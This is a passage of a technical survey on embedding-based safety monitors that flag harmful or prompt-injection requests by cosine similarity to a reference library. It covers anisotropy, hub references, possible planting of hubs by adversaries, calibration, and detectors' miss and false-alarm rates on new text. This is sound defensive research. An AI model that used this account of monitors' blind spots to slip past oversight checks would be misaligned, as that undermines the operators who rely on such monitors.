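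The remaining error arises because a distance counts irrelevant features, even when the embeddings also contain the right ones. This problem bears more directly on cosine similarity. Li and colleagues looked for the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar images together and kept only the number of directions that worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the selection again required the unfamiliar images, and the 32 directions that helped most with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on two others.

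They also tried giving the classifier examples of unfamiliar things, which is close to what the builder of a known-unsafe library does. A network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The network is a trained classifier, not a nearest-reference rule, but the examples of "anything else" helped only with similar objects, as the theory predicts for a library.

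A good objection to the dog experiment is that its network had seen only three kinds of object, far fewer than any network used in a real monitor. The encoders in similarity monitors learn from enormous collections of text, so they should have features for many things that the monitor's builder never thought of. Dietterich and Guyer's gain from 80 additional classes supports this, and Li and colleagues themselves report that broad pretraining generally improves detection.

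Li and colleagues tested the reply with DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data. On a difficult set of unfamiliar images chosen to resemble ImageNet, the oracle still had an error (1 minus AUROC) of more than 5%. So the reply is largely right that the model had most of the features it needed. But the best practical detector performed well below the oracle, and much of the gap closed only when they used the unfamiliar images to help select the relevant directions.

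These experiments used images, and text encoders may organize their features differently. The reply also answers only half of the objection. A broad encoder may well represent what makes a new request harmful, along with its topic, language, length and tone, but plain cosine similarity cannot give harmfulness more weight than the rest. A builder can learn such weights from labeled examples, though they will reflect only the features that mattered for harms people have already found.

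## Measurements of embedding spaces: crowded vectors and hubs

Real embeddings crowd into a narrow range of directions (anisotropy), and a few of them, called hubs, are the nearest neighbors of many others. Crowding mostly changes how a given cosine similarity should be interpreted. Hubs are a bigger problem because they can make harmless items look more suspicious than harmful ones.

### How crowded the vectors are

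Researchers usually measure anisotropy by drawing pairs of texts at random and averaging their cosines:

$$a = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(e(x_i), e(y_i)\big)$$

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) estimates the average cosine $a$ from 10,000 random pairs of vectors for each layer of a model. It is close to 0 if the vectors point evenly in all directions and close to 1 if they point almost the same way. The paper also divides the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. For vectors of length 1, the square of this ratio is the average cosine over all pairs, so the two measures give the same information. At $a = 0.7$, the average vector has a length of 0.84, which means that the texts have, on average, a large component in one common direction.

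The best-known measurements come from Ethayarajh (2019), *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, which studied the vectors that three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, compute for each word in a sentence. In GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. This average affects how other scores should be read. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of a word means that the model represents them as nearly the same if random words average 0, but as less alike than random words if random words average 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from every score before interpreting it.

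Those vectors came from models that weren't trained to compare texts. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen encoders with up to seven billion parameters, including ten built for comparison by cosine and nine ordinary language models. Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if a single coordinate holds more than 1% of the total variance. By that standard, eight of the nine ordinary language models were crowded, compared with one of the ten built for cosine. GPT-2 was again the extreme case. One coordinate held 41% of its variance, the vectors effectively used about two of their 768 dimensions, and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

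Parupudi then tested how well cosine and eighteen other measures matched the correct labels when ranking sentence pairs by similarity. On well-spread encoders, cosine's rank correlation with the labels averaged 0.602, and the best alternative added only 0.001. On crowded encoders, cosine averaged 0.324 and the best alternative added 0.055. The most successful alternative ranks the coordinates within each vector and compares the two rankings, so a very large coordinate counts only as the top rank, whereas in cosine it can outweigh all the others combined. On tasks with yes-or-no labels, the best alternative raised AUROC on crowded encoders by an average of 0.028.

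Cosine is therefore a reasonable choice for a monitor that uses a purpose-built encoder. Using the hidden states of a general language model takes less effort but works less well, and a better similarity measure recovers only a small part of the difference. Even an encoder trained for comparison by cosine can have crowded vectors, as E5-Mistral did.

### What a high baseline does to a score

A simple model shows how a common direction affects the score. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of a direction $m$ shared by all texts and a remainder $z_x$ that depends on the text:

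$$e(x) = \sqrt{a}\,m + \sqrt{1-a}\,z_x$$

Here $z_x$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $m$. Multiplying two such vectors gives

$$\cos = a + (1-a)\,r$$

where $r$ is the cosine between the two remainders. For unrelated texts, $r$ averages 0, so their cosine averages $a$. With $a = 0.7$, a cosine of 0.8 means that $r$ is only $0.1/0.3$, or 0.33. The next table gives the value of $r$ for three cosines.

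| Cosine | $r$ if $a = 0$ | $r$ if $a = 0.3$ | $r$ if $a = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 | -0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The first row uses the threshold that Alanova and colleagues chose for their encoder. On an encoder with $a = 0.7$, the same threshold would be below the average score of unrelated pairs, so the monitor would flag almost everything. Loghmani (2026), in *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval*, puts the baseline for many encoders between 0.3 and 0.7 and advises setting any threshold well above it. That range is too wide to help much with a particular monitor, but a builder can easily measure the baseline by scoring random pairs.

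A high baseline alone doesn't make a monitor worse at distinguishing harmful items from harmless ones. Because $a + (1-a)r$ rises whenever $r$ does, the value of $a$ doesn't affect the suspicion ranking or the AUROC, and the operator only has to move the threshold.

*Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that high baseline similarity hardly matters in search, where a language model can ignore irrelevant results, but makes any system that needs a fixed threshold fail. In its example, unrelated pairs average 0.75 and real links 0.95, and no threshold separates them across millions of items. The averages alone don't establish this, since a threshold of 0.85 would work if all scores stayed close to them. It would fail if the scores of unrelated pairs varied enough for some to reach 0.95, which becomes more likely as the number of pairs grows.

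The order does change if texts contain different amounts of the shared direction. If $a_x$ is the item's amount and $a_y$ the reference's, the formula becomes

$$\cos = \sqrt{a_x a_y} + \sqrt{(1-a_x)(1-a_y)}\;r$$

In an example with invented values, the reference has $a_y = 0.7$. A harmless item with $a_x = 0.9$ that otherwise hardly resembles the reference ($r = 0.1$) scores 0.81. A harmful item with $a_x = 0.5$ and a real resemblance to the reference ($r = 0.4$) scores 0.75. Any threshold that catches the harmful item therefore also flags the harmless one.

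### Centering, whitening and contrastive training

Centering subtracts the average vector $\mu$ from every embedding before the monitor computes a cosine. If all texts contain the same amount of the shared direction, centering removes it completely, and the new cosine is $r$. If the amounts differ, centering removes only the average amount, so a text with an unusually large amount keeps some of it.

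Centering also can't fix a cloud of vectors that is much longer in one direction than in others. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) contrasts the average cosine with IsoScore, which measures how evenly a cloud uses its dimensions and doesn't change when the whole cloud moves. A round cloud far from the origin has a high average cosine and a perfect IsoScore, and centering fixes it. A long, thin cloud already centered on the origin can have an average cosine of 0 even though one direction dominates every comparison. Parupudi's results fit this distinction, since the gain from replacing cosine had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the largest coordinate but only 0.69 with the average cosine of random pairs.

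Whitening deals with the shape of the cloud as well as its position. It subtracts the average and then rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary along each direction. If their standard deviation is 10 along one of the matrix's main directions and 1 along another, whitening divides their coordinates along the first by 10 and leaves those along the second unchanged.

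Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, estimated the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ from 100,000 text samples per model. Before whitening, the average cosine was 0.997 for GPT-2 and 0.192 for GloVe, an older set of word vectors. Whitening brought both close to zero. When they repeated 70 cosine-based tests of social bias after whitening, more than 30% of the results gained or lost statistical significance. Whitening therefore changes which items are most similar to one another, which a uniform shift can't do. For the most crowded models, it also improved agreement with standard benchmarks of word similarity.

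A builder can also delete only the strongest directions. When Parupudi removed the ten strongest from crowded encoders, cosine's average rank correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions made little difference. On well-spread encoders, removing the ten strongest lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information.

A correction could harm a safety monitor by suppressing a direction that distinguishes harmful requests or enlarging one that is mostly noise. A benchmark of general sentence similarity would not reveal either problem. The poor results of Mahalanobis distance in the image experiments are another reason for caution, because it is nearly the same as ordinary distance between whitened vectors. A builder would need labeled harmful and harmless items to find out whether whitening helps.

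Contrastive training changes the encoder itself. Developers train it on pairs of texts that belong together, bringing the vectors in each pair closer and pushing the vectors of other texts away. The pushing spreads the vectors out, which probably explains why nearly all the purpose-built encoders in Parupudi's test had well-spread vectors. However, if the developers paired texts by subject, the encoder won't separate harmful from harmless texts on the same subject, even if its vectors are perfectly evenly spread.

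A crowded space may be less of a problem than its average cosine suggests. In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) report that Cai and colleagues found that embeddings form separate clusters and spread evenly within them. Ding and colleagues tested three methods that force a more even spread while a model learns a task, and none gave consistent gains in language understanding, translation or summarization. The method that evened out the vectors most lowered scores on BLEU, a standard measure of agreement with human translations, from 26 to 23 for English-Romanian and from 23 to 16 for German-English.

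Their models had trained layers on top of the embeddings, and such layers can learn to ignore a direction that all texts share, which cosine similarity can't do. The experiment therefore suggests that crowded vectors still contain the information a task needs, but it doesn't show whether centering would help a nearest-reference rule. If the clusters correspond to subjects, two unrelated questions about banking would have a higher cosine similarity than two random texts, so a bank should measure its baseline on banking questions.

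### Hubs and why high dimensions produce them

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, count how often each item appears among the nearest neighbors of the others. For an item $x$ in a collection, $N_k(x)$ is the number of other items that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbors. The average of $N_k$ is always $k$, since every item has exactly $k$ places to fill. The distribution may be very uneven, however, and its skew measures how uneven:

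$$S_{N_k} = \frac{E\big[(N_k - \mu_{N_k})^3\big]}{\sigma_{N_k}^3}$$

Here $\mu_{N_k}$ and $\sigma_{N_k}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. A symmetric distribution has a skew of 0. A large positive skew means that a few items, the hubs, have very high counts. Antihubs are items that are neighbors of few or no other items.

In a simulation with 10,000 normally distributed random points, Radovanović and colleagues found a skew of 0.1 in three dimensions, 2.1 in twenty and 19.2 in a hundred. Across 50 real datasets, they found that skew had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the number of dimensions the data effectively used.

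Hubs arise because some points are closer to the center of the data than others. If $y$ is a random point from a cloud with center $\mu$, its average squared distance from a fixed point $x$ is

$$E\|x-y\|^2 = \|x-\mu\|^2 + E\|y-\mu\|^2$$

The second term is the same for every $x$, so a point near the center is closer to the other points on average. This holds in any number of dimensions, but with only a few dimensions, distances between points vary so much that being slightly closer on average rarely determines which neighbor is nearest.

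In high-dimensional data, the distances between points are nearly equal. With normally distributed data in 100 dimensions, most points are about 10 units from the center and about 14.1 from one another, and the distances between points have a standard deviation of only about 0.9. A point 8.6 units from the center is on average 13.2 from the others, about 0.9 closer than is typical. That difference is as large as the standard deviation, so the point appears in many lists of nearest neighbors. Radovanović and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, the difference keeps growing with the number of dimensions once there are enough of them.

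Cosine similarity scales all vectors to length 1, which puts them at the same distance from the origin. This can reduce the problem when the cloud of vectors is centered on the origin. Nielsen and Hansen (2023) simulated such a cloud in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, and scaling lowered the skew in the highest dimension from 11.6 to 0.4. A crowded cloud isn't centered on the origin, so after scaling, some vectors are still closer than others to the average direction. Centering the cloud may not fully solve this, since Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs in real data tend to be near the centers of individual clusters.

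Nielsen and Hansen also measured four widely used sentence encoders. The skew was between 6.6 and 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, but only about 2 on Yahoo Answers, which the encoders' developers had used in training. Nielsen and Hansen suggest that training on a dataset can reduce its hubness. Training doesn't fully explain the difference, because the skew was also about 2 on AG News, a set of news articles. Dirty data probably contributed too. 20 Newsgroups contained 268 texts that were empty or consisted only of spaces, and ten of these were each among the ten nearest neighbors of more than a hundred texts. Removing blank and malformed entries from a monitor's library, as Alanova and colleagues did, is therefore an easy first step.

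*HypRAG* (2026) reports a much more extreme case. It ran 6,980 search queries over 100,000 passages and recorded the top ten results for each query. With one way of combining word vectors into a passage vector, 97.45% of the passages never appeared, so about 2,550 passages filled all 69,800 places. Even perfectly balanced results would have left out at least 30% of the passages, because there were fewer places than passages. Hubness can also depend on the incoming items. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) found that adding noise to queries made it much worse.

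### What a hub does in a reference library

$N_k$ is computed from fixed-length lists of neighbors. Instead of using such lists, a monitor with a threshold flags an item if any reference is close enough. Radovanović and colleagues remark that hubness does not occur when a system connects all points within a fixed distance of each other. A reference can be the nearest neighbor of every harmless request and still raise no alarms if its cosine similarity with them stays below the threshold.

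The cause of hubness still matters, because a central position raises a reference's cosine with everything. Under the formula with unequal shares, a harmless request with $a_x = 0.5$ has a cosine of 0.50 with a typical unrelated reference, whose share is also 0.5. With an unrelated reference whose share is 0.9, the same request has a cosine of 0.67, which exceeds a threshold of 0.66 and raises a false alarm.

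A reference with a share of only 0.1 has the opposite problem. An item with $a_x = 0.5$ triggers it only if $r$ is at least 0.65, compared with 0.32 for the typical reference, so it will catch close rewordings but few looser variants. References for the most unusual harms in a library may well have shares this low, since Radovanović and colleagues found that antihubs are typically outliers.

Hubness applies more directly to monitors that classify an item by a vote among its nearest entries, like the ten-neighbor monitor that Galinkin and Sablotny tested. A hub can count in the vote on thousands of unrelated items. In a library of known-normal examples, a harmless example that is close to everything makes strange behavior look familiar, so the monitor misses cases it should have flagged.

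High counts aren't always a mistake. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, studied how language models match a context to possible next words. A few words, such as "the", ranked near the top for very many contexts, which was reasonable because those words are common. On one dataset, the model Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub and 28% when it wasn't. But when they compared the models' internal vectors with one another by ordinary distance, they found hubs with no such justification.

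A plainly worded request for help with a crime could match many unsafe items because it really does resemble them. The maintainer of a library can check whether a reference's matches are legitimate by running harmless traffic through the monitor and counting the alarms each reference causes. A reference that matches many attacks and few harmless items is useful. A reference with few matches is harder to judge, since one that has never matched anything may be badly placed or may describe an attack that nobody has tried again.

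Anyone who can add entries to a library can deliberately plant hubs in it. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for this threat in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*.

### Correcting for hubs

The standard corrections replace the raw distance between two items with a distance relative to their surroundings. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, compare two approaches. Local scaling divides by how far away each item's neighbors usually are:

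$$LS(d_{x,y}) = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{x,y}^2}{\sigma_x \sigma_y}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbor. The experiments used a more stable variant called NICDM, which divides the distance by $\sqrt{\mu_x \mu_y}$, where $\mu_x$ is the average distance from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbors. A hub is close to many other points, so its $\mu$ is small, and dividing by a small value increases its scaled distances.

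Mutual proximity, which Schnitzer and colleagues introduced, uses the whole collection. It is the share of the $n$ items that are farther from $x$ than $y$ is and also farther from $y$ than $x$ is:

$$MP(d_{x,y}) = \frac{\big|\{j : d_{x,j} > d_{x,y}\} \cap \{j : d_{y,j} > d_{y,x}\}\big|}{n}$$

Two items get a high score only if each is unusually close to the other, compared with the other's distances to the remaining items. A hub has many close neighbors, so a random item rarely stands out among them.

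Across 30 datasets, the average skew fell from 2.5 to 0.94 with NICDM and to 0.29 with mutual proximity. Nearest-neighbor classification became more accurate mainly in datasets where the skew had been above about 1.4. In the most extreme dataset, a collection of Twitter posts about musicians, accuracy rose from 32% to 48% with NICDM and to 49% with mutual proximity.

A third correction, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), comes from *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), which matches words between languages. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) writes it as

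$$CSLS(x,y) = 2\cos(x,y) - r_T(x) - r_S(y)$$

In a monitor, $r_T(x)$ would be the new item's average cosine with its ten nearest references, and $r_S(y)$ would be the reference's average cosine with its ten nearest items in a sample of traffic. *Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out that $r_T(x)$ can be left out when choosing a translation for one word, because it is the same for every candidate. It does affect a monitor's results, because a monitor compares different items against one threshold.

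CSLS can rank a near-copy of a known attack below a much looser match, because it penalizes an item for having many close references. Suppose the library contains ten versions of a well-known jailbreak, each with $r_S(y) = 0.5$, and a new rewording has a cosine of 0.9 with all ten. Its CSLS score is $1.8 - 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.40$. Another item has a cosine of 0.7 with its nearest reference and 0.4 with the next nine, for an average of 0.43. With the same $r_S(y)$, it scores $1.4 - 0.43 - 0.5 = 0.47$, so it looks more suspicious than the rewording.

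Leaving out $r_T(x)$ avoids this. The rule becomes $2\cos(x,y) - r_S(y) \ge t$, which gives each reference its own cosine threshold, $(t + r_S(y))/2$, and that threshold is higher for hubs. CaseLaw already gives each stored case its own threshold, though for a different reason.

When the library contains only known-normal items, local scaling can hide the outliers that the monitor is supposed to find. Suppose a typical new item and the references are each at distance 1 from their nearest neighbors. NICDM gives the new item a score of 1. An unusual item is at distance 4 from its nearest references, but its $\mu_x$ is also about 4, so its score is only $4/\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$.

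Exact mutual proximity takes a lot of computation because it needs the distances from each new item to the entire collection. Schnitzer and colleagues show that a sample of as few as 30 items can be enough if the distances are normally distributed. In Nielsen and Hansen's experiment, the ten blank texts with more than a hundred neighbors each were still hubs after the correction. They removed these hubs by reshaping every coordinate to follow a normal distribution and scaling the vectors to length 1 before applying mutual proximity. The combination lowered the skew on the forum posts to about 2 for all four encoders and reduced classification errors by 7% to 9%.

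CSLS also leaves large hubs in place. In a test on image search with 8,231 queries and 3,248 images, *MINER* (2026) found that CSLS cut the share of images that never appeared in the results from 1.6% to 0.4%. The most frequent image still appeared 182 times, down from 212, while the average was about 25. These experiments all measure classification, translation or search, so they don't show how much a correction would reduce a monitor's false alarms at a fixed threshold.

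### The cost of a larger library

Every reference gives a harmless item one more chance to match by accident. If the probability of an accidental match is $p$ for each of $N$ references, and the matches are independent, the share of harmless items flagged is

$$1 - (1-p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-Np}$$

If each reference has a 0.00001 probability of a match, a library of 1,000 references would flag 1.0% of cases, one of 10,000 would flag 9.5%, and one of 100,000 would flag 63%.

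With 10,000 references, the operator has to raise the threshold until $p$ is about one in a million to bring false alarms back to 1%. How far the threshold must rise depends on how the cosines of unrelated pairs vary. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The table gives the threshold that keeps false alarms at 1% and the value of $r$ from the shared-component model with $a = 0.40$.

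| References | Accidental matches allowed per reference | Threshold | $r$ at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The threshold rises slowly, but the monitor can then miss new kinds of attack that it would have caught at a lower threshold. A rewording with a cosine of 0.9 to its original is flagged in every row. If a new kind of attack has a cosine of 0.75 to its nearest reference, the monitor with 100 references flags it, but the one with 10,000 misses it unless the larger library also contains something closer. A larger library therefore helps the monitor catch more future attacks only if the new entries raise those attacks' cosine to their nearest reference by more than the threshold has to rise.

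Real references aren't independent, since two versions of the same jailbreak tend to match the same harmless items. At their loose setting, Alanova and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 63.2% with a quarter of the library and 80.1% with all of it. If the references had been independent, the rate would have risen to 98.2%. Quadrupling the library therefore had the same effect as adding only about 60% more independent references. Overlap between references would explain this, and so would a group of harmless prompts that are far from anything unsafe. If overlap is the main reason, many of the added entries cause few extra false alarms but also add little coverage.

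When hubs cause the false alarms, a maintainer can reduce them without weakening the other references. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 references are hubs, each with a 0.001 chance of matching a harmless item, and that the other 9,900 never match one. The monitor still flags 9.5% of harmless items. Raising the threshold for the whole library would weaken all 10,000 references to fix a problem with 100 of them. The maintainer can instead find the hubs by counting each reference's alarms on harmless traffic, then raise only their thresholds and leave the other 9,900 unchanged.

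## Tests of calibration: what a similarity score means when the model or data changes

An operator sets a threshold for one encoder, one stream of text and one collection of known attacks, but the operator may later switch encoders, users may start sending a new kind of text, or someone may attempt a new kind of misbehavior. Calibration adjusts a score, or the threshold applied to it, so that the score matches what people take it to mean. In experiments, calibration fixes most of the problems caused by a new encoder. It works on new kinds of text only if the operator refits it, and it helps with new kinds of misbehavior only in special cases.

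### The same cosine on six encoders

In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran the same sentence pairs through six widely used encoders to see how much a cosine's meaning depends on the encoder. The pairs came from the STS Benchmark, where people rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 5. Tacheny rescaled the ratings to 0–1, fitted the calibration on 5,749 pairs and tested it on 1,379 others.

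All six encoders ranked the pairs well, with rank correlations to the human ratings between 0.813 and 0.864, but the human rating that matched a given cosine varied widely. Test pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. People gave 24.5% of the test pairs a rating of at least 0.8, but the share with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5%. The two most extreme encoders, E5 and GTE, give nearly all pairs scores in a narrow band near the top, an effect of anisotropy.

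Tacheny measures the mismatch with the expected calibration error. The calculation sorts the $N$ pairs into ten bins by score, takes the gap between the average score $\bar{s}_b$ and the average human rating $\bar{h}_b$ in each bin, and weights the gap by the number of pairs $n_b$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \bar{h}_b - \bar{s}_b \right|$$

For the raw cosines, this error ranged from 0.042 to 0.359, and every encoder overestimated similarity.

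### Three maps onto the human scale

Tacheny's remedy leaves the embeddings alone and translates each encoder's cosine into the human scale with an increasing function. The simplest of the three functions tested is an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers:

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ps+q)}}$$

The slope $p$ stretches the narrow band of an encoder's scores, and the offset $q$ moves the band's center. Beta calibration adds a third parameter, so the curve can rise at different rates near the top and the bottom. Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never goes down, without assuming any other shape.

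All three maps reduced the calibration error on the test pairs to between 0.013 and 0.039. Tacheny then accepted every pair scoring at least 0.8 and measured the precision, which is the share of accepted pairs that people had also rated at least 0.8.

| Encoder | Pairs accepted, raw cosine | Precision, raw cosine | Precision, calibrated (range over three maps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 78.9–80.6% |
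| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 78.9–83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 84.9–85.0% |
| BGE | 41.8% | 52.3% | 83.1–84.9% |
| E5 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 83.1–85.9% |
| GTE | 84.5% | 29.0% | 78.9–82.8% |

Calibration raised precision from 29.0–73.4% to 78.9–85.9%. At a raw cosine of 0.8, GTE accepted 84.5% of all pairs. Only 24.5% of pairs were similar, so a precision of 29.0% means that GTE accepted practically every similar pair. Its precision rose because the calibrated threshold corresponds to a higher raw cosine, which excludes most of the dissimilar pairs and probably some of the similar ones.

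The choice of calibration map matters only near the top of the scale. The S-shaped curve can't reach 1 even when the cosine is 1, and none of the test pairs reached a calibrated score of 0.9. An operator who raised the threshold to 0.9 to be safe could miss near-copies of stored attacks. Beta calibration and isotonic regression don't have this limit.

### Why calibration cannot change a ranking

Let $g$ be strictly increasing. Then for any two items $x$ and $y$,

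$$s(x) > s(y) \iff g(s(x)) > g(s(y)), \qquad s(x) = s(y) \iff g(s(x)) = g(s(y))$$

AUROC is built only from the probabilities of these two events for a random unsafe and a random acceptable item, so it doesn't change.

The same goes for every pair of detection rate and false alarm rate, because flagging at $g(\tau)$ on the new scale selects the same items as flagging at $\tau$ on the old one. Calibration can improve a threshold, but it can't rank a missed kind of harm above the harmless items that now score higher. Isotonic regression is a slight exception because its flat steps give some unequal scores the same value. In Tacheny's test, those ties changed the rank correlation by at most 0.0007.

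The proof assumes one map for all items. A builder who fits a separate map for each reference or language can change how items from different groups rank against each other, as the reference-specific thresholds for hubs do. That amounts to a new scoring rule, and the builder needs data from each group to fit it.

### A new encoder

Calibration reduced the average difference between two encoders' scores for the same sentence pair from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078. It can't reduce the difference to zero, because any two encoders rank two sentence pairs in opposite orders in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons, and an increasing map can't reverse an encoder's ranking. A monitor that switches encoders will therefore flag somewhat different items even after perfect calibration.

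Two studies from other fields found the same dependence on the encoder. *G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) matched idioms across languages by comparing their English explanations. It scored the same 18,785 pairs with an OpenAI encoder and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A threshold of 0.716 kept 6,027 pairs with the OpenAI encoder and 14,108 with Qwen. The Qwen scores were 0.11 higher on average, but subtracting 0.11 wouldn't have aligned the two sets, because the difference ranged from 0.01 at the 10th percentile to 0.21 at the 90th. The encoders also ranked the pairs differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.784.

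Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026), in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, searched for pieces of device software that could be reused in another device. They chose a threshold for each of eight encoders, ranging from 0.528 to 0.915. The exact values are fragile because, by the paper's formula, each threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring pair that passed four compatibility checks, and only 8 to 23 pairs per encoder passed. The wide spread is still consistent with Tacheny's results.

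Tacheny scored pairs chosen in advance, while a monitor keeps only the best match in its library. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to overstate similarity, so people might rate that pair as less similar than its calibrated score suggests.

Semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is close enough to an old one, also keep only the best match. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine encoders for this use. The best scored 0.833 on a standard precision measure computed on labeled pairs. The same encoder scored 0.445 on a measure of how precise the cache stays as it answers more questions, using the best match in the whole pool for each. Even a perfect ranking could reach only about 0.81 on this second measure, which accounts for about half of the drop. Baral and colleagues point out that no rescaling that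 preserves the order of the scores can recover the rest. Recovering it takes a different training objective or a score that compares each candidate with the others in the pool.

The operator of a monitor can adapt to a new encoder without any human ratings. It is enough to run a sample $C$ of harmless items through the new encoder and set the threshold at the score that only a share $\alpha$ of them exceed:

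$$\tau = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

Here $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the harmless items' scores, so with 2,000 harmless items and a target of 1% false alarms, the threshold is at about the 20th-highest score. Conformal p-values use the same idea. The method accounts for taking the maximum over the library, because each score in the sample is already an item's best match. It sets only the false alarm rate, and the detection rate still depends on how well the new encoder separates harmful from harmless items.

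Trained detectors can need a new threshold even when only the random seed changes between training runs. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same prompt-injection classifier five times on the same data, and the threshold that worked best on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A nearest-reference monitor avoids this problem as long as it keeps the same encoder, because it has no trained layer on top.

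### A new kind of text

Tacheny applied the maps fitted on the STS Benchmark, unchanged, to two other datasets. SICK-R has 9,927 pairs that people scored for relatedness on a scale from 1 to 5. For STR-2022, annotators looked at four pairs at a time and picked the most and least related. The dataset's scores come from these choices, and Tacheny used 5,231 of the scored pairs.

The calibration didn't transfer to other datasets. The calibrated scores' error rose to between 0.064 and 0.111 on SICK-R and to between 0.079 and 0.140 on STR-2022, and they now underestimated the human scores. For three of the six encoders, calibrated scores were less accurate than raw cosines on both datasets. Calibration raised all-mpnet's error from 0.041 to about 0.11 on SICK-R and from 0.046 to about 0.14 on STR-2022. It still reduced E5's large error, from 0.252 to just under 0.10 on SICK-R and from 0.340 to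 about 0.14 on STR-2022.

The encoders stayed comparable with one another. The average difference between two encoders' scores fell from 0.169 to between 0.074 and 0.078 on SICK-R, and from 0.232 to between 0.081 and 0.085 on STR-2022, much as it had on the original benchmark. All six encoders' scores shifted in the same direction, so Tacheny looks for the cause in the data. Two sentences can be related without meaning the same thing, which would explain why the calibrated values were furthest off in the middle of the scale and about right near 0.8. The experiment can't confirm this, because the sentences and the instructions both changed. If this explanation is right, a monitor's calibrated score would remain interpretable for close rewordings but become unreliable for looser variants, which are the items that test whether the monitor generalizes.

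With safety detectors, the errors on new text are mostly false alarms. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal states in *Beyond AUROC*. One of them, MTK, has a reference library of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. Unlike the nearest-reference rule, it looks at how the two groups are mixed among a prompt's neighbors in each layer, and flags prompts whose pattern differs from that of harmless prompts.

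Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the language model. With only 200 prompts, chance could raise the rate to about 9%, but it doesn't explain most of these results. When they set the threshold on ToxicChat prompts instead, the false alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts was 3.2% to 5.4%.

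Refitting on the new text corrected the false alarm rate but also showed that much of the earlier detection had depended on a loose threshold. With Llama-2, the threshold from Dolly caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve attack families, but it also flagged 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. The corrected threshold caught 57.0% of attacks.

New text can also cause misses. In Shire and Kim's test, a classifier built on the language model DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of injections phrased in programming vocabulary, though it caught nearly all of those phrased in medical, legal or financial vocabulary. A simpler classifier that counts words caught as many injections as before but flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts. Always raising the threshold for new text, or always lowering it, would therefore make one of these failures worse.

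For some text, no threshold is good enough. Shire and Kim collected harmless prompts about security and AI from public sources and tried every threshold on their three trained classifiers, repeating the training five times for the neural ones. No classifier reached an overall F1 score (which balances misses against false alarms) of at least 0.95 while keeping its false alarm rate on these prompts at 10% or less. Applying an increasing map to the scores wouldn't have helped, by the proof above.

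### A new kind of misbehavior

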